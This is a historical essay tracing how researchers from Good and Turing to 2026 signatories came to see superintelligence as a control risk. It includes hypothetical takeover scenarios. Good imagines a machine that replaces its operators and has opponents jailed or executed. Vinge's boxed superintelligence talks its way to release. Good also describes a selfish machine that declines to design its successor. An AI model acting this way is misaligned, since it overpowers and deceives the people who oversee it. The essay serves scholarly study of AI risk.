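# How AI researchers came to see superintelligence as a risk to control as well as a goal to pursue

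## What is said to have changed, and how it can be checked

Superintelligence usually means an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Scientists were writing about it before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In the usual account, early writers treated such a machine as something to build, most of their successors stopped discussing it, and since about 2014 a growing number of researchers have described it as something people could lose control of. By 2026 they included senior figures at the companies trying to build it. Historians and participants disagree about when this change happened, how many researchers it affected and what caused it.

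The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of" such a machine, which could then design better machines in what Good called an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Good's paper as its first reference and warns that humanity could lose control over AI in such an explosion. Chan and colleagues want governments to find ways to steer and constrain what may follow from it. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies that develop the most capable models, also put their names to the paper.

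### The terms

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Later definitions set different thresholds. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. His 2014 definition compares the machine with humans in general, not the best of them. It appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey paper that Vincent Müller and Bostrom wrote about a decade before its present online posting. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune news report *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, used the word for AI that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. A researcher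 could therefore welcome superintelligence as Bostrom defined it in 2014 and consistently oppose it as Nolan described it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a human, but usage varies here too. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) apply the term to AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and say they have no very precise definition in mind. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) told survey respondents that AGI means systems better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. That is close to what others call superintelligence, so a respondent who thought AGI was far off might have thought it was near under Fisher and Severini's looser definition.

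I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion as the process by which machines that design better machines leave human intelligence far behind. Chan and colleagues define it by speed, as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their definition does not require a machine that beats people at everything.

Alignment means making an AI system act on the aims its designers or users intend. Burden and colleagues define it more broadly, as behaving according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on loss of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that even writers who discuss it at length seldom explain what control is. They propose that being in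 control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. Most warnings about superintelligence concern the narrower sense of control over the AI system.

### Four frames

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that settles which question people ask about it. Writers on superintelligence have used four.

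Some texts present superintelligence as a goal to pursue and discuss how to build it, what it would cost and when it might arrive. Most of Good's paper takes this approach. After a few pages on what the machine would be worth, Good turned to memory, meaning and neural circuitry. Eliezer Yudkowsky also began by treating superintelligence as a goal. Burden and colleagues recount that when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, its mission was to build safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do.

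Many researchers have instead regarded superintelligence as a remote or mistaken idea that distracts from better work. Müller and Bostrom observed in the mid-2010s that general AI had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most of the field, which was working on specific scientific and engineering problems. Critics of AI safety are more hostile to the idea. *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises the argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that both the movement's fears and its fantasy of artificial superintelligence come from a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. The paper also criticises company safety policies for focusing on catastrophe and leaving other harms out of the conditions that require a company to act.

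People who see superintelligence as a risk to control, but keep building toward it, must ask on what terms the work may continue. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Under their request, development would continue in the meantime. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a stronger proposal from the same month, in which the major powers would agree to a verified slowdown and companies in several countries would scale up "slowly and safely" over perhaps a decade.

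In the last frame, superintelligence is something not to build. This idea is older than computers. Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines in 1863, and Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger, opens with that episode. The open letter that Nolan covered in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable. Because the ban is conditional, the letter's position is close to that of people who want to build superintelligence under control, but the two positions differ on who must prove what before work continues.

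One person can hold two of these frames at once. Good called for building the machine early, but within a few pages he granted that its value could be positive or negative ("the sign is uncertain") and that the human race might become redundant.

A frame also differs from a belief about how likely the danger is. Researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% for Yann LeCun through about 50% for Hinton to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned estimates of about 10 to 25% in interviews, and all three kept their companies developing AI. Conversely, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim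 Report)* (2024), some experts think loss of control is improbable but still want it considered because the harm would be so severe.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives a rough measure of how loosely researchers' estimates of danger are tied to the way they frame superintelligence. In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two shares total 119%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some of them may have had catastrophes without AGI in mind. Even so, a rise in researchers' estimates of danger would not by itself show that their frame had changed, and a new frame can spread while the estimates stay the same.

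### The usual account in three periods

Burden and colleagues divide the history into three periods. They describe thought about the subject until about 2000 as speculative. Alan Turing admitted in 1950 to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and the astronomer Martin Rees later placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophets of a singularity, at or beyond "the visionary fringe". A singularity is a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid.

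The second period runs from 2000 to 2014. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others used decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to model an advanced AI as an agent that picks the action with the highest expected value. They then asked what such an agent would do with a badly chosen goal. Research centres and online communities formed around this work, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected its results.

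In the third period the subject became an academic discipline. Neural networks had been succeeding at one task after another since 2012, and the book had drawn attention, so researchers and funding arrived. The newcomers ran experiments, built benchmarks, and disputed older assumptions, such as the idea that AI would advance in one sudden jump. Burden and colleagues still counted only hundreds of people working on the problem in 2023.

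The chronology below takes its earliest entries from Muehlhauser's timeline.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing writes that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control | *AI Risk & Opportunity* |
| 1965 | Good publishes the paper on the ultraintelligent machine | Good |
| 1970 | Good proposes an association to consider the machine's implications | *AI Risk & Opportunity* |
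| 1993 | Vinge's essay on the singularity raises the possible extinction of the human race | Burden and colleagues |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute | Burden and colleagues |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | Burden and colleagues |
| 2012 | Deep neural networks start their run of successes | Burden and colleagues |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Burden and colleagues |
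| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety issues its statement on extinction risk; Hinton leaves Google | Fisher and Severini |
| October 2025 | An open letter calls for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and controllable | Nolan |
| July 2026 | More than 1,200 AI company employees ask for tools to slow development if needed | Nolan |
| September 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and scientists at AI companies warn of an intelligence explosion | Chan and colleagues |

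Muehlhauser's timeline lists new warnings in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, so the shift cannot be when somebody first saw the danger. It is harder to tell how common such worries were. A reader complained in a comment that the timeline was a "cherry picked set", and argued that people seldom publish criticism of an idea before it becomes popular.

The three-period account is also limited because it is a history of the people who worried. Burden and colleagues, who wrote it, share the worry and close with an appeal to "redouble our efforts". They trace how a concern became a discipline but don't establish how far it spread among the much larger number of AI researchers outside it. Even for the Singularity Institute, which set out to build advanced AI and later turned to its dangers, they concede that nobody is sure when the change happened.

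Other writers start the story elsewhere. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Fisher and Severini go back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a law of accelerating progress from coal extraction, and follow his line of thought into the singularity movement of the 1980s and 1990s. Starting with Turing makes the worry look like a conclusion that able computer scientists reach on their own, while starting with a movement makes it look like something people pick up from one another.

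### Four candidate causes

If new arguments persuaded researchers to change their views, those researchers should be able to name the arguments, and the people who know the arguments best should worry most. Field found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. But the worry may have come first, since people who already worry have more reason to read about these ideas. And 63% of respondents had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", while 77% thought concern was warranted, so many must have become concerned for other reasons.

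Advances in AI capability are the obvious alternative explanation. If they drove the change, concern should rise after visible jumps in what AI systems can do, including among people who have read none of the philosophy. Chan and colleagues argue largely from recent measurements of such advances. At Anthropic, for example, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

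Another possible explanation is new funding and new networks. *Whose Safety?* cites Ahmed and colleagues, who in 2023 described AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared commitments and methods and, in this case, overlapping funders. *Mind the Gap!* stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats existential risk as a long-term moral priority. If this explanation is right, concern should be most common among people close to the grants and fellowships, and should spread through personal ties. This is hard to test because worried donors tend to fund people who were already worried.

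The most cynical of the four explanations is that companies warn about AI because it serves their interests. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects some chief executives of warning about AI to win regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. Andreessen has a financial interest in the other side of that question. If the charge is right, companies should issue more warnings when they have a chance of getting regulation that helps them, and should stop short of anything that would hurt them. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy circles often dismiss talk of AGI as a "marketing ploy", while the companies' engineers pursue it "as an entirely serious goal". Her testimony counts against the idea that the talk is only marketing, though sincere engineers can work for a company that profits from alarm.

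Deep learning's first successes, Bostrom's book and the money that followed all came within a few years, so dates alone cannot show how much each contributed. Burden and colleagues credit the book and the technology jointly with attracting talent and funds.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A published text shows that someone had an idea by a certain date. Published texts over-represent people who like to speculate in print, and perhaps people who worry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that sets out the sceptical case systematically. Later writers also quote selectively. James Barrat remarked on Gizmodo that Good's definition is "rarely left out of discussions of artificial intelligence", and Burden and colleagues quote it without the opening sentence about survival. Private letters and meeting records can reveal what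 people thought but did not print, though only for the few whose papers survive. Anyone can test whether a theoretical argument is valid, but that does not show whom it convinced. Organisational records give dates and sums, but not whether belief led to the funding or the funding led to belief. The behaviour of AI systems shows what researchers could observe, though two people can read one incident in opposite ways. Personal accounts give reasons that no other source has, but they are given from memory, after the event. Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Company documents are more reliable on what companies promised than on what they did, and their vocabulary differs. A table of company safety frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "loss of control" as a risk category for xAI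 and Naver, "misalignment" for Google and "AI self-improvement" for OpenAI, so a search for one phrase would miss at least half of these companies. A signature on a joint statement shows only that someone agreed with that text on that day. Only surveys count the researchers who never wrote about the subject, and their results depend on who replies. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten answered. Most of the safety researchers who answered came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

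## What the pioneers published, 1950 to 1993

Published texts are the earliest evidence about the shift, and they allow a test of a common claim. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI's pioneers for the most part gave no serious thought to risk. If he was right, later writers discovered the danger. Otherwise, some pioneers knew of it and carried on, and the shift needs a different explanation. The answer depends on who counts as a pioneer and how much a person must write before it counts as serious thought.

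### Good's argument from 1959 to 1965

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, and Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two were already discussing intelligent machines then. Good set out the danger in a technical report on perceptrons, simple networks of artificial neurons that learn to recognise shapes (Good, 1959). He had first presented the material in an IBM-sponsored lecture on 17 December 1958. The report's technical problem was whether a newborn baby or a machine would form the concepts of square and circle, and whether it would need rewards for correct answers.

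In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good then considered a machine able to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, people would hand over every problem of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He did not explain how to give a machine an aim, or how to check that it had the right one. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Good's guess that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That put it between about 1972 and 1989.

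Good returned to the subject in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, and described the route in more detail. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one to match the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than any science ever had. In a footnote he cited the IBM report and a page of a statistics journal from 1951, so the idea may be older than the lecture.

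In the 1962 article, Good foresaw overpopulation (because machines would help eliminate disease), unemployment, and conflict between rival machines, but he did not mention extermination. To prevent conflict, he wanted a single "oracle" under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to hold a summit and connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

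In the article, Good still wrote that the machines would give useful political advice only if they were properly "motivated". He answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain by saying that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine to replace it, so he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

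The 1965 paper contains the version that later writers quote. Its argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
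5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition guarantees only part of step 3. A machine that beats every human designer can build better machines than people can, but not necessarily one better than itself. Step 4 also needs the improvements to continue through many generations, and Good simply called the explosion unquestionable. He had also pointed out three years earlier that a machine able to design its successor might decline to do so.

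The argument also depends on somebody building the first such machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money, though he gave no calculation to support that figure.

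Good's first sentence made human survival depend on building this machine early. Barrat links this claim to Good's belief that only better thinking could save people from the nuclear arms race and other threats of the time. The proviso in step 5 makes the benefit depend on control. Together, the two claims imply that people need the machine and need it to be docile, but Good did not discuss what they should do if they could build the machine but not make it docile. His suggestion that the machine would explain how to control it is circular, because people could rely on the explanation only if the machine were already working in their interest. Good took the same approach in 1982, when, according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he suggested that one way to design an ethical machine might be to build an ultraintelligent one first and ask it to solve the philosophical problems.

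Good discussed control most carefully in 1970, by which time he had moved his forecast to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Some people had proposed standing ready to cut the power. Good answered with a series of steps the machine could take. It could recommend who should operate it, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

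### The missing proviso and the late reversal

Barrat complains that writers who quote the 1965 passage almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso. He overstates how often this happens, since Vinge (1993) and Bostrom (2014) both quoted the proviso. But organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does omit the proviso, ending the sentence with a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make".

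Nobody seems to have studied why writers cut Good's proviso, but it is easy to drop because it comes at the end of the sentence, which is complete and more striking without it. Good himself left it out later in the paper, when he called it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and "that it will be the last invention that man need make". Writers who wanted to explain the explosion and had no particular interest in control didn't need the proviso. But the shortened quotation makes Good sound more confident than he does in the paper.

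Good's own confidence did not last, according to Barrat. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In it he quoted the sentence about survival, dated it to the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

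Good submitted the biography, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of thirty years, who first remembered that Good had changed his mind and then found a copy among his papers. A document in Good's own words is much better evidence than a recollection, but it reached the public through one writer, who argues in his book that AI may end the human era. Barrat is also not always exact about dates. He says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, well over a year after the IBM lecture. Even so, the quoted words are specific, and Good's 1959 and 1970 texts make his change of mind easy to believe.

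When Virginia Tech, Good's university, reissued the paper as a technical report in March 2005, his abstract still opened with the sentence about survival. A reprint would normally keep the original wording, so this does not show that he had changed his mind back, but anyone who looked up the paper in 2005 would have found only his 1965 view. He had reversed that view because, by 1998, he thought rivalry between countries made the takeover unstoppable, though in 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle their countries' rivalry.

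### Turing, Wiener and the wrong purpose

Turing had talked about machines taking control before Good published any of this. He raised the possibility in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. In another broadcast that year, he considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Even then, he said, people "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

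Turing gave no reason why machines would use their power badly and no advice on how to stop them. Historians disagree about his tone. His line about machines taking control refers to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, and some readers take his broadcasts as a joke mocking intellectuals who feared for their status.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can produce things people did not put into them, contrary to popular belief. His example was IBM's program for playing checkers (draughts), which adjusted the weights it gave to different features of the board according to which games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener argued that as machines learn, their designers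 stop understanding many of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions.

Wiener then turned to the speed of machines. People control a machine through feedback, by seeing what it does and correcting it. If it acts faster than they can follow, they may not know that they should switch it off until it is too late, even though the switch works. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because they do not feel where their limbs are.

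Wiener warned that a machine may follow its instructions literally, with results people don't want. He pictured a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. A computer that learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the game's rules didn't match what the country wanted. He concluded that if people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

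None of this requires superintelligence. Wiener thought the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, and the bottle factory in his example is barely intelligent. But he expected the problem to grow as machines became more capable, and compared it to a contradiction in slavery: owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and blamed it mainly on people's intellectual laziness.

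### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom the checkers program had beaten, answered Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, in September 1960. A machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and it has no will. He argued that, barring the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he wrote, must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

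Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for *Fortune*, described Samuel's position in more detail. Samuel knew exactly why he lost to his own program. It had one routine for remembering past positions and their outcomes and another for improving its judgement of positions. It won through perfect memory, accuracy and speed, using no information or technique beyond human reach. Samuel agreed with much of what the enthusiasts predicted. He expected programs that would change their own rules or tell a machine how to design and construct a more powerful one. But he insisted that no machine would do so until somebody had shown it how, which takes a higher order of understanding than the machine has. Human understanding would therefore have to improve before machines could, and that understanding would bring control.

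Samuel admitted one apparent exception, which was that people might build a network as complex as the brain that could act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That estimate is wrong, because Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections per cell give a total of about $10 billion.

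Samuel's reply answers the fear that machines will develop a will of their own and rebel. It is a weaker answer to the example of the bottle factory, which has no will and ruins its owner by following the owner's instruction. Wiener expected the trouble to come from what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", since a program can derive a disastrous step from an aim that looked harmless. The two men disagreed mainly about whether anyone can build a capable machine without understanding it. Samuel thought understanding had to come first. Wiener conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but thought they might do so years too late. Good took a position closer to Wiener's in a note to his 1962 article, where he expected machines that learn by reinforcement to make decisions whose logic their designers did not fully understand. The later success of neural networks,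 which learn from data much that nobody has explicitly programmed, counts against Samuel's view.

He did not change his mind. Samuel (1981), in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. Samuel pointed out that the computer had by then contributed greatly to human progress and that the disasters Wiener feared had not happened. This was a fair point about the machines of 1981, but neither side had expected the hardest test to come that early.

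### Simon's and Minsky's forecasts

Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote about machine intelligence mainly as something to achieve. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new theorem and write music of aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Burck reported that Simon still stood by the forecast with three years left. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997.

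Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Burck, who counted Minsky among the optimists, quoted Minsky's belief that an era "dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines" was quite possibly about to begin. Minsky treated the schedule as a matter of effort. He said a machine able to hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, and "if we loaf, we may never have it".

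Some of the most famous forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser shows that this comes from a passage about the division of labour, in which Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years and would reach genius level within months after that. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has so many other errors that historians should probably not use the quotation.

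The reliable forecasts are bold even without it, and none includes a condition like Good's proviso. One possible reason is that some researchers thought superhuman ability was the wrong target. Wilks, himself an AI researcher, recalls that Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert called this target the "superhuman-human fallacy" and thought AI should model what ordinary people do, a problem he found more interesting and demanding. Researchers who held that view had little reason to publish on controlling a superhuman machine.

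### How far the claim about the pioneers holds

Bostrom's claim is too strong if the pioneers include Turing, Wiener and Good. Between 1951 and 1970, the three published work on the prospect of machines taking over, the problem of giving them the wrong purpose, the need to give them good aims, and reasons an off switch might fail. Bostrom knew of Good, and "for the most part" allows for exceptions, but these exceptions were prominent, appearing in *Science* and on the BBC.

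The claim is more accurate if "pioneers" means the people who wrote the first AI programs. Turing and Good came to the subject from mathematics and statistics, and Wiener from cybernetics. Among the people who wrote the programs, Samuel considered the risk and concluded that it was not real. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts of the period do not mention it, though Muehlhauser's timeline lists a 1984 text by Minsky among the writings on machine goals that go wrong. Wilks notes that Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early conversation program ELIZA, published a warning in 1976. That warning was about how people use computers, not about superintelligence. Even Good wrote about the risk only briefly. His 1959 warning takes up a few sentences of a report on perceptrons, and his 1965 condition about control is half a sentence.

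The general public could read about the danger. Burck's 1964 article opens with three fears, one of which is that computers will reduce people to "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role". It also describes an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who worried that military computers would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. Burck found these warnings one-sided but thought only fools would ignore them.

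These texts cannot establish how many researchers privately agreed. Burck reported that AI researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously", even about what they had already achieved. The pressures on what they published also changed. Until about 1973, a bold forecast could attract interest and money. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that, partly because the early forecasts had failed so badly. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott described the field as always having been on the border of respectability. Researchers in such a field had reason to keep quiet about superintelligence whether they welcomed or feared the idea, so the scarcity of published discussion in the following years may reflect caution more than indifference.

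### Moravec's successors and Vinge's extinction

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's successors, the children of the title. He acknowledged that machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition with them, and so "threaten our existence".

Moravec argued for building them anyway, because "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He expected that sooner or later a deadly virus would evolve, an asteroid would strike or the sun would expand. A bigger and more competent culture can deal with larger disasters, and the largest ones are rare, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever. This argument resembles the first sentence of Good's paper, but Good wanted people to survive, while Moravec wanted to preserve a culture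 that machines could carry on without them. His list of disasters is also a poor argument for haste, because the sun will not expand for billions of years, which leaves plenty of time to build the machines carefully.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge described much the same event but was far less comfortable with it. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented the essay at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Soon afterwards, he wrote, "the human era will be ended". He considered the physical extinction of the human race one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening, given how people treat animals.

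Vinge quoted Good's argument, including its proviso, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could confine it. If a prisoner thinks a million times faster than the guards, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of their time, and over enough such years the prisoner will find some "helpful advice" that happens to lead to release. Vinge also thought that built-in rules would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the dangerous kind. He expected competition to defeat laws against such machines too, since a ban would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

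The remaining option was to influence how the change began. Vinge recommended more work on combining people and computers, for instance through better interfaces or by letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He added that he was not proposing any cut in AI research funding.

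## Private letters and the 1972 Lake Como meeting

Letters and meeting papers from 1970 to 1973 show some of what AI researchers told one another outside their published work. In them, several leaders of the field discussed how people might lose control of intelligent machines, and most of them were content to leave the matter for later.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives in Britain and the United States. Donald Michie organised the meeting. He had worked with I. J. Good as a wartime codebreaker and now directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. The expert speakers included John McCarthy, whose 1956 workshop at Dartmouth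 gave artificial intelligence its name, Cordell Green of Stanford, and researchers from Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi Electric. The only participant from outside the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie called the "lay assessor".

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the meeting and provided the villa, after almost two years of correspondence with Michie. In April 1971 he planned to call it "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", and he described its subject entirely in terms of threats: unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers. By June 1972 the title referred to the "social implications" of the research, and the group's terms of reference included benefits. Powell reads the new title as a shift from moral responsibility to consequences. This matters because researchers can forecast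 consequences without asking whether they should change what they do.

Michie's reading list included Good's 1965 paper and an article by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who objected to leaving the public's protection to computer scientists. Michie also relied on a paper by his former Edinburgh colleague Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist, and sent it to the foundation to justify the grant. Gregory argued that whether a machine should act as a judge was a moral question, which nobody could settle by measuring outcomes.

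Gregory did not attend, and the meeting took a different approach. Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. It asked when machines would approach adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". William Olson, the villa's director, thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. One psychologist, Jean Hayes Michie, was at the villa with her husband. He insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference, but Olson counted her among the wives.

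Green's outline of the discussion lists these dangers:

- people losing their freedom as machines take over decisions
- "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems"
- automatic networks that run cities and disregard human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs"
- tyranny within democracies, through better means of watching and persuading people
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

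The group also discussed remedies, such as having governments control access to large databases, which would hinder the megalomaniacs. To guard against loss of control, they proposed more research on programs that could understand other programs. Nobody seems to have proposed less research of any kind. In the conclusion they all signed, the participants acknowledged that computing and automation were having increasingly important social consequences, but held that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they recommended no action.

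Eight months after the meeting, Michie (1973) described it to readers of *Nature* in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The only danger he described at length was that city dwellers might come to depend on networks for traffic, police, banking and sewage that nobody could fully understand or control. He suggested auditing computer programs and writing programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems. He left out the megalomaniacs, the tyranny and the international competition, and gave more space to benefits, such as factories that could again make one-off goods. The danger he published resembles Norbert Wiener's worry about machines that outpace their operators, and it does not require a machine cleverer than people.

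### McCarthy's letter and memorandum

McCarthy was blunter in private. On 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the meeting, he wrote to Michie from Stanford (Powell places him at MIT) and set out in eleven numbered points what he would argue there. He began by saying it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans "in every way". He thought some fundamental discoveries were missing and that one of them might require a genius like Newton or Einstein, so the work could take five hundred years or only five. Muehlhauser traced McCarthy's "five to 500 years" back to a 1977 article, but the letter shows that he already held this view in 1972.

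McCarthy thought science fiction was wrong to imagine robots and people as equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent when the next generation of computers arrived. Good had reached a similar conclusion by supposing that the machine would design its own successor, while McCarthy assumed only that hardware would keep improving as it already was.

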